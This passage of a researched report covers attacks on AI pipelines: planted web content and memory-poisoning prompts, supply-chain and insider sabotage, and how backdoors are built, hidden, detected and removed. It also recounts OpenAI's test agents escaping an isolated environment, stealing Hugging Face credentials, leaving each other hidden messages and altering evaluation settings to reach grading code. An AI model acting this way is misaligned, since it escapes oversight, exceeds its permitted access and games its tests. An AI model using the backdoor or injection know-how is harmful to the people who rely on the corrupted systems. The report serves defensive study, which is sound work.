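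In a larger study, *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. They appeared most often on well-documented topics, where a data void should not be the cause. Only 1% of these citations were to the covert Pravda network, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The answers were generally factual, and citations of these sources did not increase before the vote, so Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame the way assistants choose sources in Russian rather than a coordinated campaign.

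Together these studies suggest that planted pages can shape answers to narrow questions, but the evidence that the Pravda network has much influence on answers to ordinary questions is weak. An attacker inside the bank can create a gap in coverage by deleting the true policy, so they don't have to search for one.

### False entries in an assistant's memory

Many assistants save notes about a user and add them to the model's input in later conversations. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) groups this memory with document collections as a place where planted content can persist across sessions. Memory differs from a document collection mainly in that one exposure to an attacker's content can affect later conversations about other subjects.

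According to Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), some companies hide instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When a user clicks the button, the hidden text tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures count attempts, so they don't show how often an assistant stored the instruction or gave worse advice because of it. Help Net Security's *That "summarize with AI" button might be manipulating you* notes that users may never know the advice was altered, even when it concerns health or money.

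Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes a hypothetical, more harmful version in which a shared document contains hidden instructions to send out the user's schedule. The instructions take effect later, through the assistant's memory, when defences are often lower and the cause is harder to trace.

At the bank, an employee's assistant might read the false refund rule and save a note that small refunds need no identity check. If the bank then deleted the false document, the note would remain, and that employee would keep getting the wrong answer while colleagues got the right one. An attacker who can write to the database of saved notes could add the same note for every employee who handles refunds, without planting a document. The bank would then have to search each person's saved notes to remove it.

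## Intrusions and insider sabotage in real pipelines, 2022 to 2026

Most of the attacks described so far have happened only in laboratories, but some intruders and employees have had enough access to corrupt a real pipeline or the software it depends on. Between 2022 and 2026, outsiders mostly used such access to copy passwords and keys. Two people working for companies in China disrupted or deleted their employers' training work, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test. There is no public evidence that any of them planted a backdoor in a model.

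### Two attacks that took credentials

PyTorch, a free software library for building and training neural networks, offers an experimental "nightly" version with the latest changes alongside its stable releases. In December 2022 the nightly version relied on a helper package that PyTorch kept on its own server. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the main public repository of Python software, and the usual installation tool chose the public copy over PyTorch's. According to PyTorch, anyone who used that tool to install the nightly version on Linux between December 25 and 30 got the attacker's package.

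When a program loaded the package, hidden code sent the attacker the machine's settings, the keys for logging in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It skipped files of about 100 kilobytes or more. That limit excluded almost any language model, since one with 7 billion parameters takes up several gigabytes, but it allowed keys and short programs. The attacker evidently wanted access to other systems. The attack did not affect users of the stable version or nightly users whose programs never loaded the helper package. PyTorch learned of the attack on December 30 and announced it the next day.

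PyTorch reported only theft. But code that can read a developer's home folder can usually also write to it, so the package could have changed training scripts or small datasets on the machines it reached.

The Miasma worm of June 2026 changed software that other people rely on. Someone used a compromised GitHub account to insert malicious code into two repositories belonging to the software company Red Hat. Within three hours, 32 Red Hat packages had new versions that stole credentials, according to getcommit.dev's *32 Red Hat Packages Had Valid Provenance. All 32 Were Compromised*, a company blog post that draws on research by the security firm Wiz. People download these packages about 80,000 times a week in total. Each malicious version carried a valid signed record of its origin because Red Hat's own automated build system had produced it.

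Batzolis and colleagues imagine an attacker taking over the automation between training and release. Miasma is a real precedent for that part of their scenario, although it did not target AI models. Their attacker also forges test records and silences alerts, and there is no evidence that anyone did so at Red Hat.

### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024 and later sued him. TechNode (2024) reported that the company alleged he had tampered with a research project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. An internal notice accused him of writing and altering code to attack the project's training runs, according to *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, published by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

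The same article relays a press report that he had put destructive code into a model that teams shared. According to that report, training results then swung between good and bad, and the engineers responsible could not find the cause. ByteDance's notice doesn't include this detail.

The case became public in October 2024 through WeChat rumours that put the damage at more than 8,000 graphics processors and millions of dollars. The headline of Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (2024) gave the figure as $10 million. ByteDance called the rumours "seriously exaggerated", according to NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*. The company confirmed that the intern had interfered with one research project but denied any effect on its online services or other commercial projects, according to TechNode. It also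 said its large language models were not involved, although NDTV's report describes them as the target.

The sums in court were much smaller. ByteDance asked for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in costs and a public apology. The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to a ruling seen by Bloomberg and described in *字节跳动前实习生田柯宇获近3000万美元融资，创办世界模型公司叫板李飞飞* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Such an award need not match the cost of the damage, so the real loss is still unknown.

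It is also unclear exactly what he changed. According to an unnamed ByteDance insider, Tian denied the attack in 2024 and blamed another intern. In 2026 he told an interviewer that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. He accepted that this was wrong but called it a vigilante act. Stopping a colleague's program is much less serious than rewriting shared training code, and the reported details of the ruling don't show which account is right.

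### Eighty-nine terabytes deleted in Beijing

A second Chinese case ended in a prison sentence. In July and August 2024, a Beijing technology company told one of its AI departments three times to move its files off an old group of servers, after which the department would lose the right to use them. On September 3, an engineer surnamed Wang, whose old account still worked, logged in to those servers. He found none of his own department's files there, then ran a command with full administrator rights to delete another department's files.

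An AI algorithm engineer's command had erased 89 terabytes of company data by the time maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later, according to the Hong Kong news outlet 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026). The lost data included years of training material and the company's models for generating 3D objects and rendering images. Training stopped while the company tried to recover the files.

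Wang said he had thought the files were useless. Prosecutors found that he had agreed to let an acquaintance secretly use the company's computing power, and concluded that he was clearing space for that person's model. In March 2026 a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan. He lost his appeal.

Deleting files is an attack on availability, but Wang's account could presumably have edited the training files too. The deletion was large enough to disrupt the system, yet staff took 17 hours to stop it. Altering a few hundred records would not have disrupted the system.

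### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the site's production infrastructure. The company didn't yet know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to be isolated. They got out and searched Hugging Face for solutions to the test.

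According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets there, took credentials for production systems, copied four private code repositories, and got the equivalent of administrator access to one group of connected machines. The day before they first extracted secrets from those servers, an agent found the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset. It confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform and passed the credentials to other agents.

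Those 14 accounts were probably the easiest way to corrupt a model, because an altered version would have appeared under its maintainer's name. How far it spread would have depended on how many people downloaded that maintainer's models.

Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). It said it had verified that its published packages and container images, the bundles from which its servers run, were clean. In a later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company went further and said that the agents had accessed the contents of five datasets, whose names suggested a link to the test, and had affected no other public models, datasets or packages. The agents had also created their own datasets, which they used to break in and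 to carry information out.

These conclusions are based on about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered from the agents' logs and matched with its own logs. Any action missing from both could have gone unnoticed. Hidden tampering is less likely, though, because the agents were trying to find the answers to a test, and changing a stranger's model would not have helped them.

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses a language model to pick out serious security alerts, detected the break-in. Much of the activity took place on a weekend, and the company later changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a person within minutes on any day.

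OpenAI took longer, and had missed earlier warnings. Around May 26, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity in a hacking evaluation, and the on-call responders advised them that they did not need to stop it. On July 5, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator control of an internal software server, and they shut the server down. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in began the next day. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until July 20. It has since acknowledged that some of the early signs could have prompted a faster response.

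According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026), five of the agents also changed evaluation settings on OpenAI's own research computers on July 19 and retrieved private grading code.

### Why nobody has reported a secretly corrupted model

One explanation is that attackers with access would rather steal credentials, which would make poisoning mainly a laboratory concern. The PyTorch and Miasma cases fit this explanation. An attacker who spreads malware through a popular package doesn't know whose machines it will reach. Keys tend to be in the same few places on each machine, and they can be used or sold immediately. To profit from corrupting a model, the attacker would have to learn what it does, alter it without breaking it and return later to exploit the change, which few criminals would do when they could steal a password instead.

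But stolen credentials can also give an attacker the access needed to corrupt something. Whoever launched Miasma used one compromised account to alter Red Hat's packages, and the altered packages stole more credentials. If those packages had stolen the password of the bank's registry administrator, the attacker could have replaced the fraud model without another break-in. Classifying attacks by what the first piece of malware did would count that one as theft.

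The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which published Banerjee and Aarne's *AI Integrity*, takes the opposite view. It holds that victims would seldom notice or disclose successful tampering, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. How weak depends on the chance that a given attack becomes public. If each attack independently has probability p of becoming public, the probability that n attacks all stay secret is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table shows how many attacks it would take to make at least one public case 95% likely.

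| Chance that one attack becomes public | Attacks needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

If half of all victims noticed and told the public, the lack of a known case would mean that such attacks were very rare, but if only one in a hundred did, there could have been more than two hundred. The experiments suggest that p is small for careful attackers, as in the lower rows. The poisoned agents that Boisvert and colleagues trained completed as many ordinary tasks as clean ones. A clumsy attacker is much easier to catch. Nobody knows the true value of p, and a small p wouldn't show that any attacks happened. It would only mean that the public record can't settle how many there were, so we would have to judge by who has the skill and a reason to try.

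The speed of disclosure varied across these cases. PyTorch announced its problem within a day, and Hugging Face within three days of the last agent activity it traced. Both had users who needed to remove a package or change their passwords. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August and spoke publicly in October, after rumours had spread. The Beijing deletion happened in September 2024, and the article describing prosecutors' account of it appeared in August 2026. OpenAI came forward after Hugging Face had announced the break-in, and Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were pressing it hard to publish more.

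So a company tends to disclose an attack quickly when outsiders have to act. A bank that found a backdoor in its own fraud model wouldn't need outsiders to act. It could restore the old model, repay the affected customers and describe the losses as ordinary fraud. This part of the institute's view seems right, even though the cases are few and all of them eventually became public.

### Who has a reason to corrupt a model

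Insiders have the least need to steal credentials because they already have some. In the two Chinese cases, one man thought his team shared computing power unfairly and the other wanted to give it away. As far as anyone has reported, neither wanted a model to give particular answers. The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt did have that aim, and xAI blamed it on an unnamed person. All of these insiders acted crudely enough for others to notice. An employee who takes money to let one merchant's payments through would have more reason to be careful, and would be missing from the record for as long as the scheme worked.

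Outside criminals usually have better options than corrupting a model, except where the model releases money, but governments can wait longer for results. The institute expects governments to have more reason to tamper as more of a rival's economy and armed forces depend on a few models. Like criminals, though, they can steal instead. A government that copies a rival's model benefits at once, while one that corrupts it has to hope that the developer doesn't retrain it, replace it or find the change. Spies with access could do both, but each extra step gives the victim another chance to detect them. The public evidence of state activity described so far consists of planted web pages, such as those of Russia's Pravda network, which require no break-in. The case for expecting state tampering therefore rests on motive, and even one confirmed attempt would make it much stronger.

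AI agents can have a motive that nobody intended to give them. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by means its developers didn't want, as "a common problem in training and evaluations". For an agent trying to score well, the most useful things in the pipeline are the answers, the grading code and the test settings, and OpenAI's agents went after all three. They used other people's Hugging Face credentials to get further into the site, but there is no report that they altered anyone's models with them. The agents' goal limited the damage in this case, since their access would have allowed far more.

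That is not very reassuring, because a different task would make different files worth changing. For example, an agent rewarded when a new model passes its safety tests might edit the pass mark or the recorded results, and the model would then be validated without really passing.

The agents may also have learned some of this behaviour in training. OpenAI's research model was trained during the weeks when agents could leave each other messages on an internal server and reach the internet without permission. After OpenAI closed those routes, agents running on that model found a new way to leave messages. The timing OpenAI describes doesn't prove that the first episode caused the second, since a capable model might have found the new method anyway. If the first episode did cause the second, a security flaw corrupted the model's training with no attacker involved, by leaving open a shortcut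 that training could reinforce.

### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty would be the most far-reaching form of subversion, because the model would look for chances to help whoever it was loyal to in any task. A company's assistant might steer contracts to one supplier, leave a weakness in security code or give a rival's staff slightly worse advice, depending on its access at the time.

Such a model would be hard to build. Banerjee's point about broad backdoors applies even more strongly here, because the model would have to hold back whenever it might be under test and still act often enough to be useful. *Sleeper Agents* showed that a planted behaviour can survive safety training. Puri and Prakash's reward models, after training on bad financial advice, also preferred bad medical advice, so a narrow set of examples can shift a model's judgement widely. Neither experiment came close to producing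 a model that chooses for itself when to act on somebody else's behalf. OpenAI's agents did pursue one aim for days through several companies' systems, which suggests that long-range planning is no longer the main obstacle, though they left thousands of recoverable actions behind.

An intern or a database administrator could corrupt part of the training, but building a hidden loyalty into a model and checking that it stays hidden would probably take repeated access to the data, the training runs and the test results. Few outsiders could keep that access unnoticed, but a small group of senior staff could, and so could an executive who gave them orders.

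If senior leaders ordered the changes, they might not count as an integrity breach in the strict sense, because someone with authority would have approved each one and the hashes, signatures and access logs would all be in order. U.S. Bank's alert caps were a similar case, except that the chief executive and the regulator didn't know about them, whereas with a loyal model the customers wouldn't know.

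## Detecting tampering and restoring a corrupted pipeline

Records of who approved which file are the cheapest defence against tampering, though they can't expose a change that senior leaders ordered. The bank can use them to detect an altered file without understanding how the model works. They don't help if the file was already corrupt when the bank approved it, so the bank also needs ways to examine the model, its data and its decisions.

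### What a signature proves

A model file's hash, typically a 256-bit number, changes if anyone alters a single parameter, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The bank can record the validated model's hash on the day of approval and later check that the file still has the same hash. But an administrator who can overwrite the model in the registry may also be able to overwrite a hash stored beside it.

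A digital signature solves this problem. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the hash. The administrator can still swap the file but can't sign the new one without the private key.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The signing program hashes every file that belongs to the model, such as the parameters, configuration and tokenizer, and can also hash datasets. It then signs the list of hashes. To check a model, the bank's software recomputes each hash, compares it with the list and verifies the signature. An edited chat template would fail this check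 even if the parameters hadn't changed, as long as the template's file is on the list.

The bank also has to decide whose signatures to accept, because the format allows certificates that anyone can create. A stranger who takes over an abandoned account name could sign a replacement model with a valid signature. Software that accepts only the original publisher's identity would reject the model, unless the stranger had taken over that identity too. The bank should also accept only the exact version it approved. Otherwise an attacker could install an older version that has a known weakness and a still-valid signature.

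By July 2025, NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle had adopted the format, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). NVIDIA uses it to sign each model version. But signatures protect only people who check them, and the users of the Caffe model with the wrong hash evidently didn't check.

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these files, but not that the model is clean or that the signer hadn't been compromised, as the Miasma packages showed. It also can't show which model a server is running. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the running model's hash with the reference hash, ideally through a hardware-protected channel.

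A provenance record goes further back and documents how the developer made the model. Banerjee and Aarne say that a full record could include the parameters, data, settings and random seeds at every training step, but expect it to need too much storage. A model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 14 gigabytes, so saving it at each of 100,000 steps would take 1.4 petabytes for the parameters alone. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest signing checkpoints along with their data sources, settings and test results, which needs much less storage but leaves the steps between checkpoints unrecorded.

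### Backdoors that no outside test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train its loan-approval model. The firm adds a hidden check that treats the least significant digits of an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a digital signature on the rest. The model approves any application with a valid signature, so the firm can sell applicants the digits they need.

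The bank can't find those digits by testing, for the same reason it can't forge a digital signature. Suppose only one 128-bit string works for a given application. A bank that tried a trillion strings a second for a year would have about one chance in 10¹⁹ of finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a firm can add such a backdoor to any model, and that a tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs has no practical way to find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. Even someone who has seen several doctored applications can't make a new one.

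The proof assumes that the signature scheme is secure, that the tester has realistic computing power and that the tester can't look inside the model. For testers who can look inside, Goldwasser and colleagues have proofs only for simple networks that start from a layer of random numbers. The firm trains such a network honestly on the right data but picks "random" numbers that secretly follow a pattern. To notice the pattern, a tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. Developers don't train language models this way, so the stronger proof doesn't apply to a bank that holds its model's file.

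An attacker who can only add labelled examples to the training data has less power to hide a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that if those examples can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many examples can teach another model to recognise it by the same training. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the secret rule defining the trigger rose together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

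But the defender needs examples that contain the trigger. The bank would get these mainly from disputed payments, and a thief who used the trigger once a week would supply only about 50 a year. The result also does not cover attackers who change the model's weights directly. Kaneko cites a 2024 method by Draguns and colleagues that puts a secret check into the weights. A registry administrator could use such a method, but a labelling contractor could not.

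Some defences don't require finding the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input. The bank could shift each loan amount by a few dollars, which would garble a signature hidden in the last digits. This works only if the bank knows how large the attacker's changes can be, and an attacker who knows about the noise can plan around it. The bank could also require the firm to prove that it ran the agreed training with random numbers the bank supplied. The proof takes considerably more computing than the training, and it doesn't help a bank that relies on the firm to choose the training method. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, recommends watching the training, because the attacker's theoretical advantage depends on a secret that a defender might learn by seeing how the model was built.

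### Searching a model for its trigger

Real attackers mostly use ordinary training, which can leave traces. The Microsoft scanner that exploits memorised poison looks for them without knowing the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue 510 times with different sampling settings, so that memorised poison can leak out.
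2. Find strings that recur across these outputs.
3. Score pieces of those strings by their effect on the model. A trigger tends to make the model process it separately from the rest of the prompt, makes the output more predictable and moves it away from what the model would otherwise have written. Keep the ten best candidates.
4. Put each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and check whether the answers change sharply.

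The test covered 47 backdoored models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean ones. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models that responded to the trigger by repeating a fixed hostile sentence, and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. In most of the misses, the trigger either didn't stand out in the leaked text or wasn't among the final ten. The scanner flagged none of the clean models, but 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in twenty.

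The search doesn't require knowing the attacker's aim, but the last step requires some knowledge of it. Bullwinkel and colleagues detected the fixed sentence by measuring how alike the answers were, and the insecure code by using a code-security tool. The bank would need its own measure, such as whether a candidate lowers the scores of known frauds. The researchers mainly tested fixed phrases, and they expect that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several layers of defence.

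Subtler triggers may never appear in the leaked text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the sampling idea on a model with a backdoor that made it misbehave when a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have activated it. The experiment didn't run the full scanner, but the scanner's later steps can only use what the sampling finds.

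*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested detection methods on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender had the parameters and knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean version for comparison. In one method, the defender tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often they caused the behaviour. This found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves. A defender couldn't try every possible five-token trigger, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ of them.

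Three automated searches for prompts that cause the behaviour never found the trigger. They found general jailbreaks instead. The backdoored models were unusually easy to jailbreak, which is a useful warning sign even if the trigger stays hidden. In *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a blog post on the same work, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that the models' scores on a truthfulness test differed from those of cleanly fine-tuned models by between −7.5 and +10 points. They made these backdoors with cheap fine-tuning, though, and a careful attacker would try to avoid such side effects. They argue that a defender has to know which behaviour to look for, because every model responds to countless harmless phrases that change what it does, such as a request to answer in Spanish.

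Other methods examine the parameters without running the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes one that often ranks a token from the trigger first among 49,152 candidates. It needs the trusted model from which the suspect model was fine-tuned, and an attacker who knows the method can defeat it during training without weakening the backdoor. For adapters, *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* reports 97% accuracy, with false alarms on under 2% of clean adapters. If one adapter in a thousand on a public site were poisoned, a 2% rate would mean about 20 false alarms for each poisoned adapter.

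### Watching what the model does

*SilentCall* (2026), a study of agents with hidden behaviour triggered by a date, recommends stress tests to find backdoors that benchmarks miss. It suggests varying the context, the available tools and the sampling settings, testing more intensively wherever the behaviour starts to shift, and judging an agent by its actions. At the bank, testers could run the same 1,000 known frauds with different dates, merchants, currencies and payment notes, and look for any detail that lowers the scores.

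A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity instead of its output. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which MacDiarmid and colleagues used simple probes to accurately distinguish the normal and triggered behaviour of sleeper agents. Bullwinkel's team considers the method unrealistic for scanning because the tester needs prompts that activate the backdoor. In live use, however, the thief supplies the trigger, so a probe that ran on every payment could raise an alarm during the first theft if the bank had trained it on similar behaviour. An attacker who expected a probe could try to train the model to evade it. Hughes and colleagues built some backdoored models to have the same internal activity as clean ones.

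If the bank has a complete record of its training data, it can also run every record back through the finished model. A trigger that the model learned from examples must appear in some of them, so the tester doesn't have to guess it. If the labels were poisoned, the model's outputs will match them, so the bank should compare the model's scores with those of an older, trusted model and investigate the payments on which they differ most. Running the records back through the model takes little compute for millions of payments but a lot for trillions of pretraining tokens. It fails if the attacker deleted the poisoned records after training, edited the parameters directly or used an inductive backdoor, which needs no example of the trigger.

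### Testing a hosted model for substitution

A customer who can't hash a provider's model can still record its answers during validation and compare them with later ones. Language models usually choose words partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently. The customer therefore needs to know whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

One way for a customer to check whether a model has changed is to measure the gap between its old and new answers, for example in how often each word appears. The customer then pools the answers, splits them at random into two groups and measures the gap again, repeating this thousands of times. If the real gap is larger than 99% of the random ones, the model or its settings have probably changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's comparison of Llama services used a related statistical test.

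Small changes in a model's behavior take many answers to detect. Suppose the approved model refers a borderline payment to an investigator 60% of the time and its replacement refers it 50% of the time. A standard test needs about 385 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A fraud model's scores are easier to check, because the bank can resend the same 1,000 archived payments every night. If an update lowered all the scores by 0.05, the bank would know the next morning and could adjust its threshold.

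The model may contain a backdoor even if the answers match. Comparing answers to questions without the trigger phrase would not have exposed Fogel and colleagues' altered templates, however many answers the customer collected. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test questions and send them to the genuine model.

### Checking data, labels and settings

Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping datasets in write-once storage, rehashing them regularly, requiring more than one person to approve changes, and logging every transformation. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, from the research group Forethought, also lists a tamper-proof record of all training data among the measures the group hopes AI companies will take.

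These measures protect data from later edits, but they also preserve any poison already in it. Filters help less than their accuracy suggests. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text from the 100 trillion tokens used to train a model with 5 trillion parameters. An attacker who needs 250 documents to get through would have to supply 250,000, which is still only 0.00029% of the data. The estimate assumes that 250 documents would be enough at a model size nearly 400 times larger than anyone has tested. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest planting known bad samples to test the filter, because an attacker may have tampered with it.

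A test set taken from the same records as the training data can contain the same false fraud labels and so fail to reveal them. A trusted test set avoids this if separate staff label its cases and the accounts that run the pipeline can't change it. Suppose it holds 200 frauds. The bank's clean model would catch about 160, typically varying by six either way through chance. The model from the earlier example, which lets a whole segment through, would catch about 124. But a test set of this size might contain no frauds involving a particular merchant, so it could miss an attack limited to that merchant.

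Having a second person relabel some cases catches narrower attacks if the bank chooses the cases well. Suppose a corrupt investigator labels one flagged fraud a day as honest. About one in 10,000 "honest" labels is then false, and a random sample of 200 has a 2% chance of including one. Sampling from the payments that the model flagged and investigators cleared works better. There are 61 of these a day, one of them falsely labelled, so a sample of 200 has a 96% chance of including at least one false label. The second labeller should check with the customer rather than rely on the case file, which the first investigator may have written. Preference labels are harder to check this way because honest annotators often disagree about which reply is better.

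Sampling payments just below the current threshold, as U.S. Bank's staff once did, exposes a raised threshold only if the sample reaches down to the approved value, which the bank should take from the approval record, not the current setting. Altered code may lower scores below that value, so the bank also needs a few samples from the rest of the range. If a trigger gives one fraud a day a score of 0.05, both samples would probably miss it among thousands of honest payments.

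Banerjee and Aarne also want more than one person to approve each deployment, an independent check that the running model matches the approved one, and a log of who approved it and after which tests. Two-person approval won't stop an administrator who can write directly to the settings database, or someone with a plausible excuse for a change, such as cutting false alarms. A log that the administrator can't edit at least preserves the date of the change and the old value. Someone still has to act on it, and OpenAI's responders let the June 2026 evaluation continue after an alert.

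### Which checks catch which attacks

The best check depends on what the attacker changed, and several checks that work for one kind of attack are useless against another.

| Harmful action | Checks that can catch it | Checks that miss it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap or edit the validated model | hash or signature check on the running files | ordinary tests; a hash the attacker can edit | reinstall from a separate copy and review decisions since the change |
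| Change a hosted model | comparison of old and new answers, if general behaviour shifts | the same comparison, if the change is a backdoor | return to the validated version, or validate the new one |
| Poison pretraining data | scanners and probes, sometimes | signatures; benchmarks | replace the supplier's model and repeat the fine-tuning |
| Poison fine-tuning data | replay of the recorded data; scanners, sometimes | benchmarks; hashes made after the poisoning | remove the records and retrain from a clean model |
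| Falsify fraud labels | second labelling; trusted test set, if the segment is large | test set taken from the same records | relabel and retrain |
| Falsify preference labels or alter the reward model | second labelling; comparison with the original reward model | scores from the corrupted reward model | restore or retrain the reward model, then retrain the chatbot |
| Alter reference documents or saved notes | comparison of the index with the original documents; review of saved notes | checks that answers match the retrieved text | restore the documents, rebuild the index and delete false notes |
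| Raise a threshold or weaken a filter | samples of what got through; protected log of settings | tests of the model alone; accuracy | reset the value and review what got through |
| Edit the system prompt, template or surrounding code | signature covering all the files; tests of the whole system | hash of the parameters alone | restore the approved files |
| Falsify test results | repeat tests by a separate team | signed approvals | retest every version approved since |

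### Why rolling back can fail

Suppose an intruder takes over a bank investigator's account on March 3 and starts relabelling old frauds. The bank discovers the intrusion on July 20. It retrains its model on the first of each month, and its registry keeps the last three versions, from May, June and July. All three learned from the false labels. If the bank keeps nightly backups for 90 days, the oldest dates from April 21, so every backup contains false labels too.

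A write-once copy from March 1 would solve much of this. The bank could list every label changed since then and recheck those cases. Meanwhile, it could reinstall the March model, but that would help only until August 1 if the next retraining used the same false labels. The bank therefore has to repair the parts in the order the pipeline uses them: labels before the models that learn from them, documents before the index, and the threshold last, because the bank chooses it from the repaired model's scores.

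The bank should first shut out the intruder, who could otherwise undo the repairs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that rollback may fail or bring back the compromise if the same accounts can alter the backups or the recovery settings. It also describes AI agents that pass hidden instructions to each other through messages and shared memory, so a rebuilt agent could pick them up again from one that nobody had cleaned. Replacing only the model would leave a malicious plug-in in place.

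If no clean version exists, the bank can try to train the backdoor out. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes a method that gets a model to output its trigger, then fine-tunes the model to respond harmlessly when the trigger appears. This reduced attack success by an average of 73% across five kinds of backdoor. A backdoor that had always worked would still work about a quarter of the time, so a thief who can try repeatedly could still succeed. Filtering out inputs that contain the recovered trigger did better, with an average detection accuracy of 95.6%, but a filter can't block a second trigger that nobody has found.

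The bank also has to recheck past payments. If the segment from the earlier example had been open since the April 1 retraining, about 1,100 payments would have gone through by July 20, roughly 990 of them fraudulent. The bank would need to score them again with a clean model, investigate those the clean model would have blocked, and correct their labels before the next retraining.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

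Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter how the systems behave. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data (data poisoning) and on pre-trained components (model poisoning). An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

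The listed uses include judging whether a person is creditworthy, but the Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The loan model that Goldwasser and colleagues imagined would therefore have to resist poisoning, while the bank's fraud model probably would not.
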